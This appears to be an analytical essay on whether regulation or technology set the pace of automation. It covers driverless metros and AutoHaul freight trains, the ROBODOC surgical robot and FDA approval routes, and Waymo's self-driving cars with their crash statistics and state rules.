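Few unattended lines began as conventional ones. UITP counted 64 unattended lines at the end of 2018 and named two completed conversions, in Nuremberg in 2009 and on Line 1, or about 3 percent of the total. It expected conversions to supply under 7 percent of the growth over the following decade. Its latest world count, *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), covers the end of 2023 and does not separate conversions from new lines. By then 60 cities had at least one unattended line. Such lines made up 14 percent of the world's 831 metro lines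 and ran for 2,279 kilometres, or 11 percent of total metro length.

China has since greatly expanded its GoA4 network, to 1,925 kilometres by 30 June 2026, according to official figures in *越来越多中国城市应用全自动无人驾驶地铁* (Mao and Bao, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. China alone probably now has nearly as much unattended track as the whole world had in 2023, although the comparison is inexact because the Chinese count covers urban rail generally and UITP's covers only metros. All the automated lines and extensions China opened in the first half of 2026 were GoA4.

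Chinese cities were building new metros quickly, which gave them many chances to install the newest system. The government also made radio-based signalling compulsory for metros, reserved bandwidth for it and paid universities to write common specifications, so in this case rules brought deployment forward.

Construction takes time even when nobody objects to the technology. In its 2018 report, UITP predicted that the length of unattended metro would triple by 2023 if confirmed projects, which governments had already approved, kept to plan. The length slightly more than doubled, though the pandemic must account for some of the shortfall.

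### London's drivers

The Victoria line opened in 1968, and in 2026 its trains still have a driver in the cab. Eight Underground lines have automatic driving, and on all of them a driver operates the doors and takes charge in an emergency.

Politicians have tried to change this. Boris Johnson, campaigning for re-election as mayor in 2012, promised the first driverless trains on the Underground within ten years. When the pandemic emptied the Tube and Transport for London (TfL) needed a bailout, the national government, by then led by Johnson, made work on driverless trains a condition of the funding.

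TfL's 2020 business case put the capital cost of driverless trains at over £7 billion and the net cost at £5.6 billion. The plan needed platform doors and kept a member of staff on every train, an arrangement known as GoA3, so it would have saved little on wages. London already had most of the benefit of automatic driving, because computers were running trains close together and braking them consistently on lines that had drivers.

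The attendant was there largely because the old Tube lines were built without escape routes for passengers, so staff have to lead people out of a stranded train. A new line can have a walkway beside the track, but adding one to a Victorian or Edwardian tunnel that barely fits the train would mean boring the tunnel again.

In December 2024 London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, confirmed that there would be no driverless Tube trains, but new trains for the Underground are designed to allow conversion to driverless operation.

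The London Underground's plan for driverless trains failed as a business case, before any regulator had a finished system to approve or reject. No safety rule prohibited driverless trains. British regulators had already accepted trains without drivers on the Docklands Light Railway, also in London, which has run that way since 1987 with an attendant aboard. In 2018, UITP's list of planned conversions to full automation included both Docklands and the Glasgow Subway.

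Safety law did add to the cost of the scheme. British operators must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and an operator that removed its drivers without providing another way to evacuate a tunnel would struggle to meet that duty. A government could make the scheme cheaper by relaxing the duty, but passengers would be less safe. This is a different problem from a delay in which a working system waits for official approval.

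The unions opposed the plan throughout. The RMT, which represents many Tube staff, has argued that driverless trains would be unsafe, waste money and lead to job cuts. Its members have an interest in keeping their jobs, but TfL took the evacuation problem seriously enough to budget for an attendant. Supporters of automation hoped it would end drivers' strikes. RMT's *Tube drivers' strike to go ahead* announces a 24-hour strike over working arrangements for 26 November 2026. But if driverless trains cannot run without an attendant, a strike by attendants could still stop them.

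Union resistance may have discouraged earlier mayors from trying to introduce driverless trains, though that effect would not appear in a business case. By 2020, such resistance was hardly needed to stop the plan, because TfL would have faced a net cost of £5.6 billion even if every union had agreed to it.

### AutoHaul and the regulator's own time

Metro histories rarely show how long the regulator took, because approval overlaps with years of tunnelling and testing. The time is easier to measure for Rio Tinto's AutoHaul system in Western Australia, which runs iron-ore trains on about 1,700 kilometres of track between the company's mines and the coast. The trains are supervised from Perth, 1,500 kilometres away. Each has around 240 wagons, is 2.4 kilometres long and carries 28,000 tonnes of ore.

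| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Rio Tinto launches its "Mine of the Future" programme |
| 2012 | Rio Tinto announces AutoHaul |
| Early 2017 | Trains begin running autonomously with a driver aboard |
| May 2018 | The regulator accredits driverless operation |
| December 2018 | Full deployment |

The 2008 and 2017 dates come from RailTech's *Rio Tinto gains accreditation for autonomous train operations*. The project ran late and its budget passed $1 billion, according to iTnews' *Rio Tinto's autonomous trains get regulatory approval*.

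The track is only partly closed, since it crosses unfenced desert and has 42 public level crossings. Australia's Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator (ONRSR) had no precedent for driverless trains of this weight on such a line. Its head of operations described the approval process in a set of slides, *Regulator approval process for autonomous heavy haul freight trains in Australia* (Doggett, 2018).

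Rio Tinto had to work through four stages: passive running, driver assistance, autonomous running with a driver aboard, and running with no driver. The regulator first approved a single movement in a yard, then a series of journeys in a controlled environment, and finally the whole operation, with conditions. The regulator examined level crossings, collision detection, the protection of people working on the track, staff training, and whether Rio Tinto could maintain the system once the engineers who built it had left. The company had to show that it was competent to manage these risks.

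Independent assessors in France, Italy, England and Australia also had to sign off on the system's safety. In National Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto's driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*, AutoHaul's principal engineer, Lido Costa, called winning over the regulator, ONRSR, one of the project's biggest challenges. His team involved ONRSR early and took its officials on test runs.

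Unlike the engineers who certified automatic landing, ONRSR does not appear to have set a maximum accident rate. Doggett lists choosing suitable safety standards among the difficulties. A regulator that assesses the operator's competence can approve a system faster than one that demands statistical proof, but outsiders then find it harder to tell how safe the system was when it was approved.

Rio Tinto's trains began running autonomously with a driver aboard about 15 months before accreditation. The regulator can therefore have added at most 15 months at the end, roughly an eighth of the time from the 2008 launch to full deployment. The true figure is probably much smaller, because Rio Tinto was testing during those months. By the time of accreditation, its trains had covered more than three million kilometres autonomously with a driver aboard, and about 65 percent of all train kilometres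 were autonomous, according to TechCentral.ie's *Rio Tinto's autonomous trains get regulator's go ahead*. The company had reported only one fully driverless run, which covered 100 kilometres.

ONRSR's officials had been visiting for 18 months by then, and much of their work therefore overlapped with the company's. After approval, Rio Tinto still needed seven months to extend driverless running across the network in phases, as planned. If the regulator had approved the system on 1 January 2017, the company would not have had the test mileage, and probably not the confidence, to run trains with no one on board.

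AutoHaul had advantages that most projects lack. One company owned the mines, trains and track, and the trains carried no passengers. The company said from the outset that no driver would lose their job. Some drivers left, and it kept others for shunting and recovering broken-down trains. A railway with many owners and a hostile workforce could easily have taken longer with the same regulator.

### Main lines and American train crews

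Ordinary passenger railways are much further behind. They mix fast and slow trains on the same tracks, with level crossings, open platforms and several operators. Automatic driving on Britain's national network began in 2018, at GoA2, on the Thameslink route through central London. Trains on a Chinese high-speed line between Beijing and Zhangjiakou drive themselves at up to 350 kilometres an hour, but the railway did not announce a grade of automation.

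European work on unattended main lines is still largely at the demonstration stage. Europe's Rail's *R2DATO presentation video for UITP stand TRA 2026* (2026) gives 2030 as the target for GoA4, including for trams. A planning document from the same EU-funded research partnership, *D9.1 Concept of migration and deployment for automating functions* (2026), proposes starting in depots and moving to main lines later, with remote driving as the fallback. It also addresses the problem that the common European signalling system shares the network with many national ones, so approval for one route would not make the equipment work on the next.

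The Washington, D.C., Metro opened in 1976 with some automatic driving. In 2009 two trains collided near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, and Metro turned the automatic driving off. Investigators blamed poor maintenance of the signalling that keeps trains apart, which is separate from the system that drives them. Metro nonetheless waited until 2024 to restore automatic driving on the Red Line, and until 2025 on the other lines. Randy Clarke, who runs Metro, told the Associated Press that the crash had "paralyzed" plans for further automation (McMurray, 2026, *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*).

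Those 15 years are one of the clearest examples in this history of a delay caused by lost confidence, since the technology had worked before 2009 and was already permitted. Metro's board has backed a plan of nearly $1 billion for the Red Line, including platform barriers, that could let trains run with nobody in the cab by 2033 at the earliest. Honolulu opened an unattended line in 2023, and Los Angeles is planning one under the Santa Monica Mountains. The Transport Workers Union says it has fought off automation in New York and elsewhere, and its president, John Samuelsen, warns that passengers could have to evacuate themselves beside an electrified rail.

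Robotaxis have overtaken driverless trains in the United States, even though roads are harder to automate than railways. A robotaxi company can add one car at a time to streets that somebody else maintains, while a transit agency has to find public money and rebuild the railway before it can remove the first driver.

In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) began requiring at least two crew members on most trains on American main lines, with exceptions for certain one-person operations that it considers low-risk. Railways can apply to start new one-person operations but must then report on their safety every year. The rule exempts trains that an operator drives by remote control. It was still in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, in August 2026. It does not cover city metros that are separate from the national network, so Honolulu's could open without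 drivers.

A railway that wanted to copy AutoHaul in the United States would need the FRA to change or waive this rule, so it is the best candidate in rail for a rule that blocks automation outright. The evidence behind the rule is disputed. The Association of American Railroads, which represents the big freight companies, said that nothing connected crew size to safety and noted that the FRA had dropped a similar proposal in 2019, according to Trains' *FRA issues rule requiring two-person train crews*. Unions replied that crew size is fundamentally a safety issue.

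The federal rule is unlikely to be the main reason American freight trains still carry crews, because railways were not running unattended trains before 2024 either, when there was no such requirement. The association itself said that companies and unions had historically settled crew sizes through collective bargaining. State laws complicate the comparison. According to the Transportation Trades Department, a federation of transport unions, at least 11 states had passed two-person requirements by 2024, although courts might not uphold them. Repealing the federal rule would return the railways to their position in 2023, with union contracts, differing state laws and no driverless freight system ready to run.

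## Surgical robots and the operations they may perform alone

Surgeons directly control nearly every robot in an operating theatre. A few machines can mill bone, remove prostate tissue or harvest hair follicles by themselves once a surgeon has approved the plan. The best known is ROBODOC, which cut its first patient's thigh bone in November 1992. German hospitals used it from 1994, but American hospitals could not buy it for ordinary use until August 2008. This 14-year gap is much weaker evidence that rules set the pace of deployment than it appears, because of the German patients' results.

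### Who moves the instruments

Surgeons used the da Vinci, the dominant surgical robot, for about 3.15 million operations in 2025, according to *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026). The surgeon sits at a console and moves hand controls, and the robot's arms, inserted through small cuts, copy the movements inside the patient. The robot can filter out hand tremor, but it doesn't decide where to cut.

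News reports often blur the difference between a robot that a surgeon steers and one that operates alone. In July 2026 the New York Sun ran Joseph Curl's *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (2026). ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) makes clear that surgeons were controlling those robots remotely and that the patients were pigs.

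Researchers grade the autonomy of surgical robots on a scale from 0 to 5. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) traces it back to the scale for self-driving cars. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) used the version below in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* to grade every surgical robot they could find that the FDA had cleared between 2015 and 2023. Level 0 means there is no robot.

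| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Robots cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | Follows or steadies the surgeon's movements | Controls every movement | 42 |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed action | Supplies the plan and starts the action | 4 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes plans for this patient, then carries one out | Chooses or revises the plan, then watches | 3 |
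| 4, high autonomy | Picks the best plan, carries it out and adjusts it | Approves the plan and supervises | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | Plans and completes the whole operation | Nothing, though a surgeon may watch | 0 |

At levels 2 to 4, a surgeon supervises the robot. At level 4 the robot must be able to finish the operation even if the surgeon never steps in, and only at level 5 could the surgeon leave the room.

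Papers apply the scale differently. *Surgery 4.0* puts robots that mill bone at level 4, while Lee and colleagues put a very similar robot at level 3. *Surgery 4.0* also puts laser eye surgery at level 4, because the laser cuts the flap and reshapes the cornea in a programmed sequence once the surgeon has set the parameters and docked the eye. By that classification, highly autonomous surgical systems have been on sale for years, though only for short tasks on a part of the body that the surgeon can hold still.

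### Three routes to the American market

A maker can bring a surgical robot to market in the United States by one of three routes. The most common is 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The FDA usually accepts laboratory tests as evidence, without requiring a trial in patients.

A new type of device has no predicate. If its risk is low or moderate, the maker can use the De Novo route, in which the FDA classifies the device by its risk. Later makers can use that device as a predicate. High-risk (Class III) devices need full premarket approval, which takes far more time and money because the maker has to show directly that the device is safe and effective.

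Lee and colleagues searched the 510(k) and De Novo databases and a national register of devices. One researcher screened 37,981 records by hand, reviewed 6,445 full documents and matched 1,620 of them to 49 distinct robots. Forty-four of the robots had come through the 510(k) route and five through De Novo. Only 19 had any clinical test data in their files, including all three robots at level 3.

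A second reader might have graded some of the robots differently. The review also counts models rather than operations, so the da Vinci counts once despite its millions of patients. Level 1 robots would surely account for more than 86 percent of operations.

Of the three robots at level 3, one mills bone for hip and knee implants, one guides needles for prostate biopsies and one harvests hair follicles. The FDA first cleared the biopsy and hair robots in 2011. The bone robot, TSolution One, dates from 2015 and succeeded ROBODOC, so the most autonomous surgical robots on the American market in 2023 were fairly old designs.

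The 510(k) route has a known weakness, which Lee and colleagues call predicate creep. Each new device differs only a little from the one before, but after many clearances the newest can be very different from the device originally tested. Lee and colleagues also report speculation that the FDA would treat robots at levels 4 and 5 as Class III, which would put small companies at a disadvantage. A robot that makes its own decisions might also count as practising medicine, which the FDA does not regulate.

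### ROBODOC in Sacramento and Frankfurt

Howard Paul, a veterinary surgeon, and William Bargar, an orthopaedic surgeon, developed ROBODOC to make hip implants fit better. Some implants are fixed without cement, so the bone has to grow into them. A surgeon normally makes the hole for the stem by hammering a toothed tool down the thigh bone, which leaves gaps around the implant.

For a ROBODOC operation, the surgeon first put three titanium pins into the bone as markers, took a scan, and chose the implant and its position on a computer. In the operating theatre, the surgeon exposed and clamped the bone, lined up the robot with the pins, and started it. The robot then milled the cavity while the surgeon watched, ready to stop it.

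| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 October 1992 | FDA permits a small trial |
| 7 November 1992 | First patient, in Sacramento, California |
| 1993 | Maker begins full premarket approval |
| 1994 | German inspectors certify ROBODOC, and a Frankfurt hospital begins using it |
| 2002 | FDA moves ROBODOC to the 510(k) route |
| 2004 to 2006 | Maker has no money to operate |
| 7 September 2007 | Maker files for 510(k) clearance |
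| 6 August 2008 | FDA clears ROBODOC for hip replacement |

The 1992 dates come from Ropp's *Robots in the Operating Room*, an article in the FDA's magazine. The first operation took nearly six hours, about twice the usual time, and the tenth, in February 1993, took two hours and 40 minutes. The 1993 and 2002 steps come from *ROBODOC advances* (2011), a history on a surgical robotics blog, and are less certain.

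Other accounts give slightly different dates. The blog dates European approval to 1996, when ROBODOC received the CE mark, which shows that a product meets European rules for sale. *Robodoc* (Caetano da Rosa, 2007), a history of the German episode, dates certification by the inspection body TÜV Rheinland to 1994. These may be different certificates, and a German court also found that the Frankfurt hospital was using the robot from 1994. The maker's timeline, in a second *ROBODOC advances* post (2011), dates the 510(k) filing to November 2007, two months later than the FDA's document does.

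German law did not require a clinical trial before certification. According to Caetano da Rosa, about 60 German hospitals bought the robot, which cost more than a million marks, and surgeons used it on roughly 10,000 patients in ten years. The Frankfurt hospital did 4,931 of these operations. Most of the others did fewer than a hundred each, so their surgeons had little chance to become skilled with the robot.

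*Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement* (Honl, Dierk and colleagues, 2003) reported a randomised trial that assigned 74 patients to surgery with the ROBODOC robot and 80 to manual surgery. The robot left patients' legs closer to equal length and placed the implant stems straighter, but it failed in 13 of the 74 operations, which surgeons had to finish by hand.

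Among the 61 patients whose robotic operation went ahead, 11 later dislocated the new hip, compared with three of the 80 in the manual group. Eight of the 61 needed another operation because of repeated dislocation or a severe limp, while none of the 78 comparable patients in the manual group did. Surgeons found a torn hip muscle tendon in all of these repeat operations, and Honl and colleagues blamed the muscle damage for the dislocations.

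Leaving out the 13 failed cases weakens the randomisation, since those patients may have differed from the rest. But even if none of them had dislocated a hip, the dislocation rate would have been 11 in 74, or 15 percent, about four times the rate in the manual group.

ROBODOC did better in other studies. *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness* (2008), which its maker, Integrated Surgical Systems, wrote for the FDA, describes two American trials in which the robot's patients scored as well on a standard hip test as patients whose surgeons operated by hand. A review, *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty*, includes a study in which five patients' thigh bones broke during manual operations. ROBODOC may therefore have been reasonably safe with some surgeons and techniques and harmful with others.

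### Lawsuits without a verdict

In January 2003 the magazine Der Spiegel published patients' accounts of lasting injuries, and within a year no German hospital was using ROBODOC, according to Caetano da Rosa. Hospitals gave up the robot because of pressure from the press, patients and lawyers, not because of its certification.

By 2007 about 200 cases were pending. Some hospitals had settled, but no court had yet ruled for a patient. American lawyers had also sued the maker in California, accusing it of using Germans as test subjects for a machine it couldn't sell at home. The court ruled that the case belonged in Germany.

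Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, decided its first ROBODOC case in *VI ZR 323/04* (2006). In a five-and-a-half-hour operation in 1995, doctors had placed the patient's hip implant exactly, but a nerve was damaged and she lost some use of her leg and foot. The court held that doctors who use a new method must tell patients that it may carry unknown risks, and that these doctors had not done so. She still lost the case because they had warned her about nerve damage, a risk of any hip replacement.

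The judges noted that in 1995 no representative study had compared ROBODOC with manual surgery. German law had not required one before hospitals bought the robot, and the lack of a study later made it harder for injured patients to prove their cases. Liability did little to delay ROBODOC's introduction in Germany, though fear of it later helped end the robot's use there. By 2007 the courts had awarded the patients nothing.

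### The 14 years between Germany and the United States

ROBODOC received its German certificate no more than about two years after its first patient, and its American clearance almost 16 years after. The FDA was responsible for only part of the difference.

The FDA at first treated ROBODOC as a Class III device because it cut patients without direct human control of the tool, according to Mark Melkerson, an FDA official cited by Ropp. By 1997, while its maker was still waiting for American approval, surgeons in six hospitals worldwide had used the robot on more than 850 patients (Pransky, *ROBODOC*, 1997). When the FDA moved it to the easier 510(k) route in 2002, the company could no longer afford to complete the process. The company stopped operating in 2004, and the project resumed only with a new owner's money. The final review took 11 months.

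The company's 510(k) filing claimed equivalence to three devices, including the da Vinci, and described ROBODOC as working "under direct control by the surgeon". The robot still milled the bone by following a preloaded plan. Melkerson, who had explained in the early 1990s why the robot needed the strict route, signed the 2008 letter that cleared it.

If the FDA had accepted that comparison in 1993, American hospitals might have bought ROBODOC in the mid-1990s, so the original classification may have delayed the maker by ten years or more. This is the best evidence in ROBODOC's history that rules determine the pace of deployment. However, Americans would then have received much the same machine as the Germans, and Honl and colleagues concluded in 2003 that it needed further development before widespread use. The maker also lost its main market when German hospitals gave up the robot, which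 added to the American delay.

The strong claim holds here only if ROBODOC was reliable enough by the mid-1990s, and there is little evidence that it was. No study shows when, or whether, the robot became as safe as a good surgeon, so the approval lag could be anywhere from zero to several years.

### Sewing and cutting soft tissue

Bone suits a robot because it is rigid. The surgeon can clamp it in place, and its shape still matches a scan taken a week earlier. Bowel slides, stretches and bleeds, so a robot has to keep tracking its position.

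The first well-known success was the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which in 2016 sewed together the cut ends of the bowel in live pigs through an open incision. The robot did about 60 percent of the stitching unaided, and people made small adjustments during the rest. In 2022 STAR did the same job in four pigs through small incisions, which is harder because there is less room to see and move. It generated several stitching plans, and a person chose one. STAR depended on markers on the tissue and on planning software that engineers had written for this task.

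Newer robots learn from recordings of surgeons. In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that one such system, SRT-H, had controlled a da Vinci robot's arms during the stage of gallbladder removal in which a surgeon clips and cuts the duct and artery. It succeeded without help on all eight gallbladders. But these were pig organs outside the body, with no bleeding or breathing motion, and eight successes in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate of almost one in three.

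*SurgVIL* (2026) identifies collecting enough recordings as the main bottleneck for such systems. Yee and colleagues in Seoul tried a cheaper method, clipping small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand instruments and recording 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. They then trained a program on the recordings and let it control two robot arms, with a live electrical cutting tool, in four other rabbits.

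The robot completed three of the four operations. With so few animals, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20 percent to 99 percent. The surgeon had to press a key to tell the robot which stage of the operation it had reached, because the stage-recognition software failed with the camera used in the live operations. Yee and colleagues do not claim full autonomy, and the system would probably count as level 2 on the scale that Lee and colleagues use.

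Robots have removed soft tissue from patients by themselves, but only in tightly confined tasks. Ropp describes a prostate robot at Imperial College London that had made preprogrammed cuts in five patients by the early 1990s. In 2017 the FDA allowed onto the market the AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water after the surgeon maps the area with ultrasound.

No robot seems to have sewn or dissected soft tissue on its own in a patient by late 2026. Nordqvist reported in September 2026 that surgeons still controlled operations in hospitals (*Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*).

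### Approval or ability

Autonomous soft-tissue surgery is limited mainly by what robots can do. Abolishing the FDA's rules would not give hospitals a robot that could remove a gallbladder alone, because nobody has built one that works reliably even in animals. ROBODOC's maker turned to Europe when it could not sell its robot in the United States. If American rules were the main obstacle now, a robot that operates alone on soft tissue would probably have reached patients in another country, although Europe has since tightened its own rules.

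American hospitals have been allowed to buy bone-milling robots since 2008, so the obstacle to their use is different. *Evidence for robots* (Shenoy and Nathwani, 2017) found that orthopaedic surgeons mostly used robots that they guide by hand. It describes a team that achieved excellent alignment in all 25 knee replacements it did with an autonomous robot, but gave the robot up because it was slow, complicated and very expensive. Cutting more precisely than a surgeon is of little benefit unless patients do better as a result.

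The approval rules probably influence what makers choose to build. A company that keeps the surgeon in charge can claim similarity to an existing robot and often avoid a clinical trial, while a level 4 robot might need full premarket approval. This gives companies a reason not to attempt level 4, which could become the main obstacle once soft-tissue robots work well.

Permission to test a robot on people seems easier to get than permission to sell it. The FDA let ROBODOC's inventors operate on ten patients after tests that included a study on 26 dogs. None of the soft-tissue robots that learn from surgeons has yet operated on that many live animals.

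## Self-driving cars and trucks under different rules

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself on ordinary roads, using cameras, radar, laser sensors and software. American states write their own rules for these cars. Arizona has required very little, California requires permits from two agencies, and New York has kept driverless services out. The leading developer, Waymo, began as a Google project and is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It carried its first passenger without a driver in October 2015 and opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix five years later. Arizona's rules did not delay it during those years. Since about 2022, rules have delayed service in some places, mostly by months, except in states that keep driverless cars out entirely.

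### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. A Level 1 car helps with either steering or speed. A Level 2 car handles both, as General Motors' Super Cruise does, but the driver must keep watching the road. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, but a person in the driver's seat must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car needs no human supervision in the conditions its maker specifies. A Level 5 car could drive in any conditions, but none exists yet.

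Waymo's cars operate at Level 4, within limits its engineers set on location, speed and weather. A company can reach Level 4 by choosing easy conditions, so the level is a poor guide to how well a car drives. The cars can send a remote worker a request for advice when their software cannot determine what to do. The operation still counts as unattended because the adviser is not in the car.

### From the desert to San Francisco

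In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered a million dollars for a vehicle that could drive itself across the Mojave Desert, but no entrant got as far as eight miles. Five vehicles completed a 132-mile course the following year. In 2007 DARPA held another race on the streets of a disused air base, where the cars had to obey traffic law and deal with other vehicles but not pedestrians. Google hired engineers from the teams that won these races.

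| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2005 | Stanford University's car wins the desert race |
| November 2007 | Carnegie Mellon University's car wins the urban race |
| 2009 | Google starts its self-driving car project |
| October 2015 | Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rides alone through Austin, Texas |
| Autumn 2017 | Waymo tests near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat |
| October 2018 | California issues its first permit for driverless tests, to Waymo |
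| October 2020 | Waymo opens driverless rides to the public near Phoenix |
| August 2023 | California lets Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour |
| March 2025 | Waymo opens its service in Austin |
| November 2025 | Waymo begins freeway rides for some passengers |
| September 2026 | Waymo opens in Denver, San Diego and Tampa |

Mahan's ride is the most sensible demonstration date because it was the first on public roads with no driver. From then, Waymo took five years to reach public service near Phoenix and almost eight to get permission for an all-day paid service in San Francisco. Counting from the 2007 race would add eight years, but the cars in that race did not encounter pedestrians, so it did not demonstrate the whole task.

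Other start dates for Waymo's service in San Francisco are defensible. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, uses 2022, the year Waymo began carrying its own employees without a driver.

By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week across the United States, according to Fortune. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) counts 15 cities with Waymo service. Other counts come to 13 or 14, partly because sources group neighbouring places differently.

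### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They had 82 percent fewer crashes involving an injury than the company would expect of human drivers over the same distance, or about 840 fewer. They had about three crashes involving a serious or fatal injury, 95 percent fewer than the 58 the company would expect of human drivers.

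| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

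Waymo's own figures come from the crash reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Waymo counts any crash in which somebody alleged an injury, regardless of fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways.

It then gives more weight to the parts of each county where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense districts. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about three quarters, judging from the published rates.

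The human crash rate varies far more between cities than Waymo's does. Waymo's reduction in crashes relative to human drivers is much larger in San Francisco than in Los Angeles, mostly because San Francisco's human drivers have a higher recorded crash rate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that such a comparison is only as reliable as its benchmark, which must match the places and conditions in which the automated cars drive.

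The result has been stable as the fleet has grown. In an early study of 7.1 million miles, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises, Waymo's researchers found 80 percent fewer injury crashes. They have since published a study of 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction has been at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 404. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, where Waymo had 88 and human drivers would have had 169. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

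Waymo has an interest in a favourable result, so the study by IIHS is a useful check. Its researchers examined federal crash reports from several companies from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes, then judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22 percent of the remaining 736 to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries.

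The results varied by city. Waymo had 76 percent fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

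Streetsblog USA also objects that the average human driver is far too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. Waymo cites a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re that found 90 percent fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars over 25 million miles than for recent models driven by people. This comparison accounts for Waymo's cars being newer than most, but not for drunk drivers.

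A driverless car also has no driver to injure, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found from state data that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Having fewer people aboard must explain some of the reduction in injuries. It can't explain most of it, because crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, which don't depend on who is aboard, fell by 82 percent too.

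Other limits of Waymo's safety data are harder to address. Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Crash counts also leave out other bad driving, such as blocking a fire engine or passing a stopped school bus.

The early study covered 7.1 million miles through October 2023, two months after California allowed the all-day paid service. Waymo's cars may have been safe enough a year or more before that, but outsiders had little statistical evidence of it until about the time California gave permission.

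### Arizona's open door

In August 2015 Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, ordered state agencies to support tests of self-driving cars. In March 2018 he set terms for cars with nobody aboard. No official had to test the car, but the company had to state in writing that the car met federal standards or had an exemption, could obey traffic law, and could bring itself to a safe stop if the system failed.

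Waymo still took a long time to use this freedom. It began testing without anyone in the driver's seat in the Phoenix suburbs in autumn 2017. It launched a paid service in December 2018, but kept an employee behind the wheel on most trips. It did not open driverless rides to everyone until October 2020, in an area of about 50 square miles. The pandemic had closed the service for several months that year, but this explains only a small part of the delay. State review did not add to the delay, because Waymo had no application to file.

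Before 2020, technology rather than regulation limited deployment in Arizona. If every other state had copied Ducey's orders in 2015, Waymo would probably have opened at about the same time, perhaps in a different suburb. Strict rules elsewhere may have slowed smaller companies by discouraging investment, but they are unlikely to have slowed the leading ones this way, because investors were putting billions of dollars into the industry at the time.

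Arizona's permissive rules also allowed testing of a car that was not ready. Uber moved its test cars to the state in December 2016, after California revoked their registrations because the company had refused to apply for a testing permit. In March 2018 one of the cars, with a safety driver at the wheel, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Governor Doug Ducey suspended Uber's tests, and Uber later sold its self-driving unit.

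Texas was even more permissive. A 2017 state law allowed cars to operate without a human driver and stopped cities from making their own rules. Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors, ran a small driverless service in Austin from late 2022 until October 2023. Waymo did not open in Austin until March 2025, more than seven years after the law passed and about 19 months after California's decision on San Francisco. By then, Waymo was already using the same software to serve the public in California, where the rules were stricter.

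Texas tightened its rules in 2025, when it passed a law requiring companies to get state authorisation to run commercial vehicles with no human aboard. Companies get this authorisation largely by stating that their vehicles meet certain conditions.

### California's two agencies

A company in California needs permission from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to put a driverless car on the road, and from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry paying passengers in it. The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. Under California DMV (2025), no company may deploy a driverless car on a public road before the department approves its application.

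The first driverless test permit was issued in October 2018. To test without a driver, companies had to notify local governments, coordinate with the police, be able to talk to passengers and monitor the cars at all times, according to Coren (2018) in *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars*. Sixty other companies had permits to test with a safety driver.

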